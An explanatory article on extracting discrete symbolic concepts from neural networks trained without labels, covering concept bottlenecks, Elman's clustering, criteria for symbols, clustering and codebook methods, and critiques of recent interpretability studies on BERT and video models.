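# Deriving symbolic concepts from unsupervised learned representations

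## Symbols, neural representations and the two directions between them

Deriving symbolic concepts from unsupervised learned representations means turning the numbers inside a neural network trained on unlabelled data into a finite list of discrete concepts. People can inspect such a list and a reasoning program can compute with it, but neither can do much with the raw numbers.

The subject joins two traditions in artificial intelligence. Symbolic systems work with explicit tokens and rules. MYCIN, an early medical program, could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks learn from examples, and they handle photographs, speech and ordinary prose far better than hand-written rules do. But what they learn is spread across many numerical weights, and nobody can read these individually as a doctor could read MYCIN's rules.

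In this field, a concept is a category or property that many inputs can share, such as "red" or "past tense". A symbol is a discrete, reusable token that stands for a concept and that rules can combine with other tokens.

### From an input to a vector

A neuron, the basic part of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A toy network with a vocabulary of three words receives "cat" as (1, 0, 0), "dog" as (0, 1, 0) and "sleep" as (0, 0, 1). These codes do not reflect the words' meanings, since every pair is the same distance apart. The input feeds two neurons, one with weights 2, 1.8 and −2, the other with weights −1, −1.2 and 1.5. Both use the logistic function, which converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. "Cat" produces the pair (0.88, 0.27), "dog" produces (0.86, 0.23) and "sleep" produces (0.12, 0.82).

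That pair of numbers is the network's representation of the word, the vector that encodes an input at some layer. "Cat" and "dog" are now about 0.04 apart, while "cat" and "sleep" are about 0.94 apart. The network now distinguishes animals from actions, but only by distance. It has no token for "animal" that a program could use in a rule.

Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers per layer. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) distinguishes local representations, where each number measures one identifiable thing, from distributed ones, where a single number means almost nothing without the others. Modern networks mostly produce distributed representations, so we need a method to extract concepts from them.

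### Training without labels

The weights above are invented. A real network gets its weights from training, in which an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In supervised training, people supply the targets, for example by labeling each photograph as a crow or a gull. In unsupervised training, nobody labels the concepts in question, and the targets come from the data itself. The term here includes self-supervised training, in which a network predicts hidden parts of its own input.

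A network trained on text usually learns to predict the next word. Given "the cat chased the", it predicts a word, and training corrects the prediction using the word that actually follows. A network can also learn to fill in a word removed from the middle of a sentence, or a patch removed from a picture. With images, it can also learn to reconstruct its input. For example, in *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), an encoder compresses a picture into vectors, a decoder rebuilds the picture from those vectors, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture.

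The choice of task matters because a network will learn a shortcut if the task allows one. A network trained to copy its input learns nothing useful unless the vector in the middle is too small, or otherwise too restricted, to hold a plain copy. With sequences, a network can reproduce each item perfectly while ignoring their order, but training it to predict the next item prevents this.

### Choosing the concepts first

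The familiar way to connect concepts and networks is for people to choose the concepts and then train the network to represent them. The clearest example is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per chosen concept and trains each neuron to match its concept. The network then makes its final prediction from that layer alone.

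In symbols, a function g maps an image x to predicted concepts, and a function f maps those concepts to an answer y. The "joint" version minimises

error of f(g(x)) on y + λ × (summed error of g(x) on the labelled concepts),

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count against the task.

For the x-rays, the model predicted a grade of arthritis from a bottleneck of 10 clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. For the birds, it predicted one of 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model's error on the x-rays was 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an unconstrained network, but it misclassified 19.9% of the bird pictures, compared with 17.5% for the unconstrained network. However, the bottleneck lets a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur change that one value and see how the grade changes.

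Koh and colleagues also tried to extract the same concepts from the ordinary network after training, by fitting a linear classifier for each one. On the birds, these classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. This is a good reason to build the concepts in from the start if somebody needs a particular one, such as wing colour, because it may not be cleanly recoverable from a network that never had to learn it. The result is much weaker evidence about what else was in the ordinary network, since the test covered only the 112 attributes already on the list.

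Somebody has to make that list and label the data with it, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the labelling as costly. The bird labels were also so noisy that Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. Later variants avoid labelling each image by hand. In one, a language model proposes the concepts, and a second model labels the images by scoring how well each picture matches a phrase. The names still come before the concept layer, so the direction is the same.

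People can also put whole rules into a network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews this work and gives the standard objective as L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C), where θ is the network's weights, L is its ordinary error, C is a set of rules, and L_sym is a penalty that grows as the network breaks them. One of the paper's toy rules is that any patient who has diabetes and is pregnant is at high risk. If the network gives such a patient a 20% chance of being high-risk, a simple penalty would be the missing 80%, and training would adjust the weights to reduce it. A larger λ makes the network follow the rules more closely, but lowers accuracy wherever a rule is wrong or incomplete. A penalty only discourages violations, so to rule them out, designers have to build the constraint into the network's structure.

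### Training the network first

The opposite direction starts without a list of concepts. Researchers train a network on an unsupervised task, freeze its weights, run many inputs through it and save the vectors it produces. They then look for structure in those vectors, such as groups that lie close together, before trying to name what they have found.

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) is an early and still very clear example of deriving symbolic categories from learned representations. Elman trained a network on English words, and clustering its internal states produced familiar categories such as noun and verb. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had already clustered the internal states of a network with the same design, trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

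The network read one word at a time and had to predict the next. Its 150 hidden neurons received the current word and a copy of their own previous state, so each representation reflected both the word and what came before it. Elman encoded each of the 29 words in the vocabulary as a string of 31 bits with a single bit switched on, so every word was the same distance from every other, as in the toy example. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and Elman joined them into one unbroken stream of 27,354 words.

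After six passes through the stream, the network had learned roughly how likely each word was to come next. The exact word was unpredictable because several could follow at any point. When Elman compared the network's outputs with the true frequencies, the average cosine between the two vectors was 0.916, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more and saved the hidden state at every word. Averaging the states for each word gave 29 vectors, and a clustering program joined the nearest ones into a tree. The tree had two main branches, verbs and nouns. The verbs split by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups of foods and breakable things. The training used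 no labels for any of these categories.

Averaging each word's hidden states creates a problem, which Elman credits Tony Plate with spotting. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar even if the network had learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all the individual occurrences without averaging and reports that this produced the same tree, with no occurrence in the wrong word's branch. This addresses the averaging problem but does not fully separate what the network learned from what its architecture carries forward even without training. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would have tested this more directly.

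In a second experiment, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", whose bit had never been on during training, and ran the frozen network on 10,000 new sentences. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. The network had not been trained on "zog", so the preceding words must have determined its position. Elman compares this to a language learner making an intelligent guess about an unfamiliar word, which seems fair, although Plate worried about this same dependence on context.

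Elman also built the categories into the data, using a sentence generator that filled templates such as "human, eating verb, food" from ready-made word classes. The experiment therefore shows a network recovering a known structure from word order, but it is weaker evidence about natural text, where nobody knows the right structure in advance. The network also had nothing that could ground the categories by linking them to things in the world. Elman repeats the psychologist Jay McClelland's joke that the task is like learning a language by listening to the radio. The labels "noun" and "verb" on the tree were added by Elman, not produced by the network.

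### How common each direction is

People who work on extracting concepts without labels often present it as the less common approach. *Neural Concept Binder* calls training from concept labels "a standard approach" and the reverse "more novel", and states that most work on visual concepts uses some form of supervision. Researchers have an incentive to present their own work as novel, so literature reviews are a useful check on this claim.

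Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, by how each combines symbols with neural networks. Extraction derives a symbolic description from a trained network, and injection imposes symbolic knowledge during training. In hybrids, symbolic steps are part of the network's own computation. Concept bottleneck models count as hybrids under this scheme.

| Years | Extraction | Injection | Hybrids |
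|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 37 | 18 | 46 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 | 42 | 69 |
| Total | 79 | 71 | 123 |

On these totals, extraction is slightly more common than injection, though it has stopped growing while the other two columns are still growing. This doesn't contradict the "less common" claim, because the review defines extraction narrowly. The extracted object has to be something like a set of rules or a decision tree that imitates the network's predictions. For a network that approves loans, it might be a set of if-then rules that lead to nearly the same approvals. Elman's tree of nouns and verbs doesn't imitate predictions, so it would not qualify. The review has no separate category for unsupervised extraction, so we can't tell from its totals how rare that is.

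The earlier review by Ciatto and colleagues also covers more extraction methods (132) than injection methods (117). It is more explicit about what it leaves out. It defines extraction as starting from a supervised model that classifies things or predicts quantities, and Ciatto and colleagues report that they know of no extraction procedure designed for unsupervised tasks. This gives only limited support to the idea that the unsupervised route is rare, because a survey that defines extraction in terms of supervised models was unlikely to find many unsupervised methods.

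Some of the work is also hard to find because fields use different terms. Stan and colleagues admit that their search terms could miss important papers from neighbouring fields, and give concept bottleneck models as an example. Research on the internal workings of language models seems at least as easy to miss, because researchers seldom describe it as symbolic.

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and researchers now routinely search the trained models for concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the language model stays frozen while the sparse autoencoder trains on its internal vectors. *Latent Terms* (2026) calls the method "a common tool". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability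 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) calls it only "promising", but surveys 138 studies of it, nearly all on language.

138 is a lot compared with the 79 extraction studies of every kind in the July review. The comparison is rough, because Stan and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, mostly from highly ranked venues, while Lamsiyah and colleagues also included preprints. "Less common" still reasonably describes work on images and papers that use the label "symbolic", but it is out of date for language models.

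## When an extracted unit counts as a symbol

A method that searches a representation for concepts nearly always returns something, such as a cluster or a codebook entry. Calling the result a symbol is a further claim, and researchers disagree about what justifies it. In July 2025, 34 specialists in combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning met at Dagstuhl in Germany. Their report, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), lists "What constitutes a symbol?" among the field's unsettled questions.

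Four conditions for counting a unit as a symbol recur in the literature, though different authors stress different ones. A symbol is discrete, it recurs across inputs, rules can combine it with other symbols, and it refers to something. A unit can meet only some of these conditions.

### The four conditions

The classic account of symbols is Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns that can be parts of larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. In a program that does algebra, "x" and "2" are symbols, "x + 2" is an expression, and simplifying is a process.

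Discreteness means that a pattern either is an "x" or is not. The vector (0.88, 0.27) for "cat" in the earlier toy network is not discrete, because another vector can differ from it by any amount, however small. Reuse means that the same "x" can occur in many places. An extracted code that occurs on only one input is more like a serial number for that input. Combination means that rules can build new expressions from existing symbols. For example, a program that has "red" and "cube" can also handle "red cube".

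Newell and Simon call reference "designation". An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a robot's token "door 3" designates a door if the robot can use the token to open that door. Newell and Simon also hold that a symbol's form does not limit what it can designate. The number 5 could stand for bowling as easily as for archery, so we cannot tell what a code stands for by inspecting it.

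These definitions are hard to apply to a trained network without a way to measure whether a unit meets them. *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (Lorello and Lippi, 2023) proposes six properties, including non-ambiguity, purity and two kinds of composability. Non-ambiguity means different things don't share a code. Purity means each thing has as few codes as possible, ideally one.

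Purity and non-ambiguity can both be measured from a table that has a row for each known category, a column for each code, and a count of how often each pair occurs. If half of the crows receive code 3 and half receive code 7, the row for crows has an entropy (a measure of spread) of 1 bit, which counts against purity. If code 5 covers crows and gulls equally, its column has an entropy of 1 bit, which counts against non-ambiguity. The purity score is the average entropy of the rows, and the non-ambiguity score is the average entropy of the columns. Zero is the best possible score for each. This test can check an unsupervised method only on data whose categories are already labeled.

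Their experiment on handwritten digits shows why non-ambiguity is not enough. They encoded each picture as a string of 4 to 24 bits and trained a classifier to read the digit from the string. When the coding layer had no learning objective, the classifier scored between 0.07 and 0.14 out of 1, about as well as guessing among ten digits. When the coding layer learned from the classifier's errors, the score was 0.95 to 0.99. Yet the unlearned codes also became almost perfectly unambiguous as the strings grew longer, presumably because 24 bits allow almost 17 million codes, so nearly every picture can have its own. A code used for only one picture is discrete and cannot be ambiguous, but it fails on reuse.

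Lorello and Lippi offer no comparable score for composability. They divide it into building larger structures from symbols and deriving new symbols by operating on existing ones, such as getting a number's successor from the number. For both, they suggest ranking each method by the operations it allows.

### The symbol grounding problem

Of these conditions, philosophers have argued most about reference. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how a system's symbols can have meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines Chinese words using other Chinese words, so a reader who knows no Chinese never learns what any of them refer to.

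Harnad proposes to solve this by grounding the names of categories in sensory representations, from the bottom up. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains the steps. A system first learns to tell inputs apart and identify them, using representations that are still sensory rather than symbolic. These representations ground a basic set of symbols, which are combined to produce the rest. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by seeing them could then learn "zebra" from a description that combines the two.

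Deriving symbols from learned representations looks a lot like this proposal. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that designing a symbol system first and then applying it to a robot inevitably creates the grounding problem, and proposes symbols that emerge from experience instead. However, this helps only if the representations have some connection to the world, which those in Elman's network lacked.

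Researchers disagree about whether Harnad's problem applies to neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states it more broadly, to cover any system whose representations have statistical links to one another but none to things in the world. The broader version seems right for this subject, because if a network's vectors have no link to dogs, replacing them with numbered codes will not create one.

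### What a method can impose

A designer can guarantee discreteness and can partly arrange for reuse and combination, but can't arrange for reference without bringing in labels.

| Condition | What the designer can impose | What depends on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Replace every vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list | Whether the vectors formed separate groups beforehand |
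| Reuse | Allow fewer codes than inputs, so that codes must repeat | Whether inputs with the same code share a property |
| Combination | Pass the codes to a program that accepts any tokens | Whether the combinations are correct for new cases |
| Reference | Nothing, without labels | Whether a code tracks something outside the network |

The middle column shows why a list of codes is weak evidence of symbols. The method produces discrete, repeating tokens regardless of what the network has learned.

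### Noise, untrained words and "grue"

The simplest test is to run a clustering program on pure noise. If the program is set to find eight groups in a thousand points scattered at random over a square, it will return eight. Every point gets a group number, each number recurs many times, and a program could use the numbers in rules, but the numbers refer only to regions of the square with borders set by the clustering program.

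One safeguard is to run the same method on a network with random weights. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did this for a method that groups a language model's vocabulary items by the signs (positive or negative) of the numbers in their vectors. In trained models, the method could detect nearly all of about 175 hand-picked categories, such as animals and metals. In copies of three models with random weights, it detected none in two and 11 in the third. Searching the random copies without labels produced one group, which included "widely", "itched" and "installed". Most of what this method finds therefore depends on training.

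Untrained vocabulary items are a harder case. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and some entries are reserved or never receive training. Nalagatla and colleagues found that these entries cluster tightly because they are untrained, not because they share a meaning. Their method accepts a group if its members' patterns are more predictable than those of a random group of the same size, so a tight cluster will easily pass. They therefore added a filter to remove groups of mostly untrained entries.

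A cluster of untrained vocabulary entries reflects a real property that its members share, and it might help an engineer find faulty entries. But that property comes from the model's training history rather than from anything the words describe, and a statistical test of whether the cluster is real cannot distinguish between these two sources.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" poses a problem that even a perfect statistical test would not solve. Something is grue if it is examined before, say, 1 January 2040 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before that date.

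The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make the term artificial. Speakers of a language with "grue" and "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise, would need the date to define "green". Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have already used successfully in predictions. That is sensible, but the preference comes from the history of a language, not from the emeralds. An extraction method also needs a source for its preferences, such as its distance measure or the number of codes it allows.

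The choice may also depend on the task, since the same objects can be divided in more than one way. Hitzler and colleagues call deciding when to introduce a new symbol a central challenge. In their example, a fruit recogniser may need only "apple", while a grocery system has to separate Fuji from Honeycrisp.

### Eight codes for a video model

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, March 2026) involves several of these problems. Liu attached an eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model trained on over a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden regions. The model doesn't have to produce images, so it has no output in which a person could see what it has learned. Liu froze the model and tested whether discrete codes could reveal structure already present in its representations.

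The data were short clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching, with at most ten videos per category. V-JEPA 2 turns each clip into 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. Liu trained a layer to compress the vectors from 1,024 numbers to 256, scaled them to the same length, and assigned each to the nearest codebook entry. Each video's code was the most common one among its patches. An earlier version that averaged the patches used only 5% of its codebook and showed no significant difference between archery and bowling.

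Liu compared three pairs of categories, choosing each pair to differ in one physical respect.

| Pair | Intended difference | Videos by code |
|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | Grip | Archery: all 5. Bowling: 90% 5, 10% 4 |
| Kite flying and high jump | Shape of object | Kite flying: 90% 5, 10% 4. High jump: all 5 |
| Marching and archery | Rhythm of movement | Marching: 70% 5, 20% 4, 10% 3. Archery: all 5 |

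Liu reports that all three differences are statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 for the first two pairs and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching. But the differences are small. Mutual information measures how much knowing a video's code reduces uncertainty about its category. Liu gives it as 0.036 bits for the first two pairs and 0.117 bits for marching, or 1.2% and 3.9% of the three bits that eight codes could carry.

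Those percentages are too low. Telling two equally common categories apart takes one bit, not three, and the reported values must be in nats (about 1.44 bits each) to match the shares in the table. With both corrections, the codes provide about 5% of the information needed to separate the first two pairs and about 17% for marching and archery.

The p-values are a more serious problem. Each category has ten videos, so the 10% in each of the first two results is a single video, which would also explain why their statistics are identical. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat patches from the same video as independent, and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos. Repeating the chi-squared test on counts of videos gives p-values of about 0.3 for the first two pairs and 0.17 for marching. None of these is significant, so the experiment has not established that the codes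 differ between categories.

Even a reliable difference between the codes for archery and bowling would face a practical version of the "grue" problem. The archery takes place outdoors and the bowling indoors, so a code for grip and a code for location would divide these videos the same way. Liu acknowledges this and claims only that the codes distinguish the categories, not that they encode grip.

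Liu also argues that any structure in the codes must come from V-JEPA 2, because the model was frozen and the codebook had no labels. This doesn't quite follow, because the compression layer was not frozen and could have created some of the clustering itself. The only objective Liu describes for that layer is to move vectors closer to codebook entries, with no term for keeping different inputs apart. Liu does concede that the codebook may impose boundaries on smooth data.

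### Whether graded differences can be symbols

Code 5 was the most common code in every category. Liu takes this to show that the model represents different actions in one shared region and separates them by gradual shifts rather than sharp boundaries. A network trained to predict physical movement might well do this, since all five activities involve human bodies under gravity. But an eight-entry codebook may be too coarse, and the compression layer may have pushed the vectors together.

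If Liu's interpretation is right, a defender could reply that many human concepts are graded too. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and no exact shade separates red from orange. Lorello and Lippi also cite earlier work that lists "graded" among six traits of symbolic behaviour, though they find such traits hard to quantify.

The reply is right that a concept can have fuzzy boundaries and still have a discrete symbol. The word "bird" is the same whether it refers to a robin or a penguin. But people apply "bird" to robins far more often than to chairs, whereas code 5 applies to almost everything in the data. If an archery or bowling video has code 5, the chance that it shows archery is only about 53%. Code 5 therefore fails the non-ambiguity criterion, even allowing for fuzzy boundaries.

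The full distribution of codes over a video's patches might contain more information than its most common code. But a list of eight frequencies is another vector, so somebody would still have to decide where to divide it into symbols.

Liu plans to enlarge the codebook to 32 or 64 entries and to require that over 80% of the videos in a category share a dominant code. Four of the five categories already meet that standard because nearly all their videos have code 5. Liu also plans to require that all three pairs differ nearly as much as marching and archery do now. This second requirement is more useful because, with more videos per category, it could show whether any of the codes distinguish one action from another.

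## Concepts as clusters: text and speech

Liu's codebook divided the video model's representations into eight regions, each a candidate concept. In Elman's tree of nouns and verbs, as in Liu's codebook, a concept is a region of representation space, and inputs are instances of the same concept if their vectors fall in the same region.

For text, the inputs are usually individual occurrences of words, because a modern language model produces a different vector each time a word appears. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of a tower's name. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) shows clusters for several of these uses, which a dictionary with one entry per spelling would have merged. The main difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundaries between clusters.

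### How clustering works

Suppose a network represents six words with these pairs of numbers:

| Word | Vector | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | (0, 0) | gull | (0, 2) |
| eel | (3, 0) | herring | (3, 2) |
| hammer | (12, 0) | saw | (12, 2) |

In k-means clustering, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the sum of the squared distances from the vectors to their centres.

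With k = 2 and starting centres at "crow" and "eel", the first pass groups "crow" with "gull" and puts the other four words together. The centres move to (0, 1) and (7.5, 1). "Eel" and "herring" are now closer to the first centre, so they join its cluster, and the program stops with four animals in one cluster and two tools in the other. The squared distances from the words to their cluster centres add up to 15. With k = 3 and starting centres at "crow", "eel" and "hammer", the program separates birds, fish and tools, and the sum falls to 6.

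The two versions give a program different vocabularies. With two clusters, it can represent a rule about animals but not one about birds. With three, it can represent a rule about birds but has no single symbol for animals.

The result also depends on the starting centres. With k = 3 and centres at "crow", "gull" and "hammer", the program groups "crow" with "eel" and "gull" with "herring", then stops at an objective value of 11 because no single reassignment would lower it. The usual remedy is to run the program several times, or to choose starting centres far apart. But "crow" and "eel" are both dark, and "gull" and "herring" are both pale, so somebody who saw only this worse result might still accept its clusters as concepts.

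Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the cheapest pair until one cluster remains. Under Ward's criterion, the price of merging clusters A and B is the amount by which the merger raises the k-means cost:

cost(A, B) = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of vectors in the two clusters, and m_A and m_B are their averages. The formula gives ½ × 2² = 2 for merging "crow" and "gull", and the same for merging the two fish or the two tools. It gives 9 for merging the birds with the fish and 147 for merging the animals with the tools. The resulting tree contains both vocabularies, with "animal" above "bird" and "fish". The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, which *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) describes as a major advantage,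 but anyone who wants a flat list of symbols still has to decide where to cut the tree.

Density-based clustering looks for crowded areas instead. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A vector is a core point if at least that many vectors, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, other vectors join if they are within the radius of a core point, and the program marks the rest as noise. With a minimum of two, a radius of 2.5 gives separate clusters for birds, fish and tools, and a radius of 3.5 merges the birds and fish. A radius of 1 makes all six words noise. The method can find clusters of any shape, and it can leave an odd vector unclassified, which k-means can't. But the result now depends on the chosen radius, as it did on k, and a single radius works badly if some concepts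 are more tightly packed than others.

### Learning the codebook

All of these methods take the vectors as they are. Vector quantisation, as neural networks use it, trains a codebook together with an encoder that can move the vectors. The encoder turns an input x into a vector z, the program replaces z with the nearest codebook entry e, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from e alone. The original version, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu published in 2017, learns the codebook by gradient descent on this loss:

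L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The decoder's reconstruction is x̂, and sg ("stop-gradient") holds whatever is inside its brackets fixed during training. The first term trains the model to reconstruct its input accurately. The second pulls the codebook entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry, and β sets its strength. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient because the choice changes abruptly, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output.

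If e is (0, 0), z is (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1, the second term moves e to (0.2, 0). An entry that is nearest to many vectors therefore moves towards their average, like a k-means centre but more slowly. Many later methods drop the second term and set each entry to a running average of its assigned vectors, which makes them even more similar to k-means.

The important difference is the encoder, which can create clusters by pushing vectors together, as Liu's compression layer could. The reconstruction term provides some protection, because the decoder could not tell inputs apart if the encoder mapped them all to the same point.

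### A thousand groups per layer

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known clustering study of a language model, though it is now mainly of historical interest. BERT is a 12-layer model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words. Most earlier work had started with a list of linguistic categories and tested whether a network encoded them. Dalvi and colleagues instead clustered BERT's representations first and looked at the categories afterwards.

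They took 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million words, and cut these to about 210,000 word occurrences. They had to do this because Ward clustering compares every pair of vectors, which takes roughly 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. They dropped words that appeared only once or more than ten times, as well as grammatical words such as "the". They then ran the sentences through BERT and sorted each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters.

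A cluster counted as matching a known category if at least 90% of its words had the same label. In the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, such as plural noun, and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. Only 39 matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share of clusters that matched a part of speech from 30% to 50%.

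Clusters based on shared strings of letters were most common at the input and became rarer with each layer. Clusters that matched parts of speech were mostly in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet peaked near the input, which is a little surprising if we expect deeper layers to capture more meaning.

Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the last layer, seeing each word in its sentence. They judged 243 clusters (87%) meaningful and gave these 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning. Many were finer than the standard categories. BERT's vectors formed one cluster for percentages and a neighbouring one for amounts of money, whereas a standard tagger labels every decimal number the same way. Other clusters separated footballers from baseball players, and land animals from sea animals and flying ones. One grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "aunt" and "granny",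 even in sentences that didn't indicate anyone's sex.

The 87% is less impressive than it looks. The annotators counted a cluster as meaningful if its words were related in any way by spelling, grammar or meaning. They also wrote the labels after seeing the clusters, and people are good at finding something in common among a few dozen words. A fairer test would have mixed in clusters from an untrained copy of BERT without telling the annotators. Removing all the frequent words probably also left a lot of names, which would help explain why capital letters did so well.

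The separate clusters for percentages and money are harder to explain by the appearance of the words. Both contain numbers that look the same ("9.6", "2.4"), so BERT must have used context to separate them.

Dalvi and colleagues also tried to extend the clusters to new text by assigning each new word to the nearest cluster average. This often put words in the wrong cluster, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes, unlike the round clusters that k-means finds. An ordinary classifier trained on the cluster labels did better, reaching 75% precision on words it had not seen.

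### From clusters to codebooks

By 2025 some of the same researchers had moved from Ward clustering to codebooks. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, a vector-quantised autoencoder. Each layer of a language model adds to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it, so the same information shows up in several layers. CLVQ-VAE reads the vectors at one layer, replaces each with one of 400 codebook entries, and trains a decoder to predict the vectors four layers higher. The researchers hope the codebook will hold each duplicated concept once.

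During training it picks randomly among the five nearest entries, favouring closer ones, so fewer entries go unused. The encoder can replace at most half of the original vector, which limits how far it can create clusters of its own. But the decoder also receives the vectors from before quantisation, so it can predict the upper layer accurately even if the codes are poor.

The main test removed concepts and measured the damage. Garg and colleagues first trained a small classifier to read the answer, such as whether a film review is positive, from a vector for the whole sentence. For each sentence they found the most influential word and looked up its codebook entry. They then removed that entry's direction from the sentence vector and ran the classifier again. For an entry c and a sentence vector s, this means replacing s with

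s − (s · c / ‖c‖²) c

which leaves s with no component along c. A bigger drop in accuracy suggests that the concept mattered more. They ran the test on four language models and three datasets (film reviews, toxic comments and news topics) and compared CLVQ-VAE with Ward clustering, a codebook trained on a single layer, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The film reviews gave these accuracies, in percent:

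| Model | Before removal | CLVQ-VAE code | Ward cluster | Cross-layer sparse autoencoder | Unrelated CLVQ-VAE code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 5.9 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 62.0 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 53.1 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 90.9 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.3 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 87.3 | 70.6 |

Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in five, clustering in three, the single-layer codebook in two, and each sparse autoencoder in one. CLVQ-VAE beat the cross-layer sparse autoencoder in ten combinations and, by the published figures, beat clustering in eight. Its advantage over clustering is real but not large or consistent.

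A classifier that had merely lost the information about whether a review is positive should score about 50%, the same as guessing. RoBERTa's 5.9% means the classifier was wrong nearly every time, so the removal must have pushed the sentence vectors across its boundary. This is a strong effect, but it's not the same as deleting a concept. RoBERTa and BERT had also been trained on the labels for each task, so their representations were no longer unsupervised in the sense used here. The largest drops all come from these two models.

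The last column shows a control in which Garg and colleagues removed a code that belonged to other words. On BERT, this caused a drop of only about 5 points, compared with 29 for removing the right code, so the effect there was mostly specific to the concept. On Qwen2.5, removing the unrelated code caused a drop of 17 points, compared with 26 for the right code. On news topics, removing the unrelated code hurt Qwen2.5's performance more than removing the right one.

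Removing sparse autoencoder latents hardly affected Llama 2 or Qwen2.5. Garg and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder splits a concept across many latents, so removing a few leaves most of it in place. Another possibility is that the test favours codebooks. A codebook entry is an average of whole representations, so removing it takes out a lot, including whatever those representations have in common, whereas a sparse autoencoder latent is meant to carry one small part of the vector.

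*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives this second explanation some support. It compared a single-layer codebook with sparse autoencoders on two newer models, measuring how much removing concepts from each changed the model's confidence. On toxic comments with Qwen3.5, removing the codebook concept changed confidence by 0.30. Removing the strongest autoencoder latent, represented by an average of whole vectors, changed it by 0.09, but switching off the five strongest latents directly changed it by 0.33. The codebook still had a larger effect than this direct method in four of the six combinations tested, so the removal method doesn't fully explain the codebook's lead, although the lead shrinks or disappears in some cases when the method changes.

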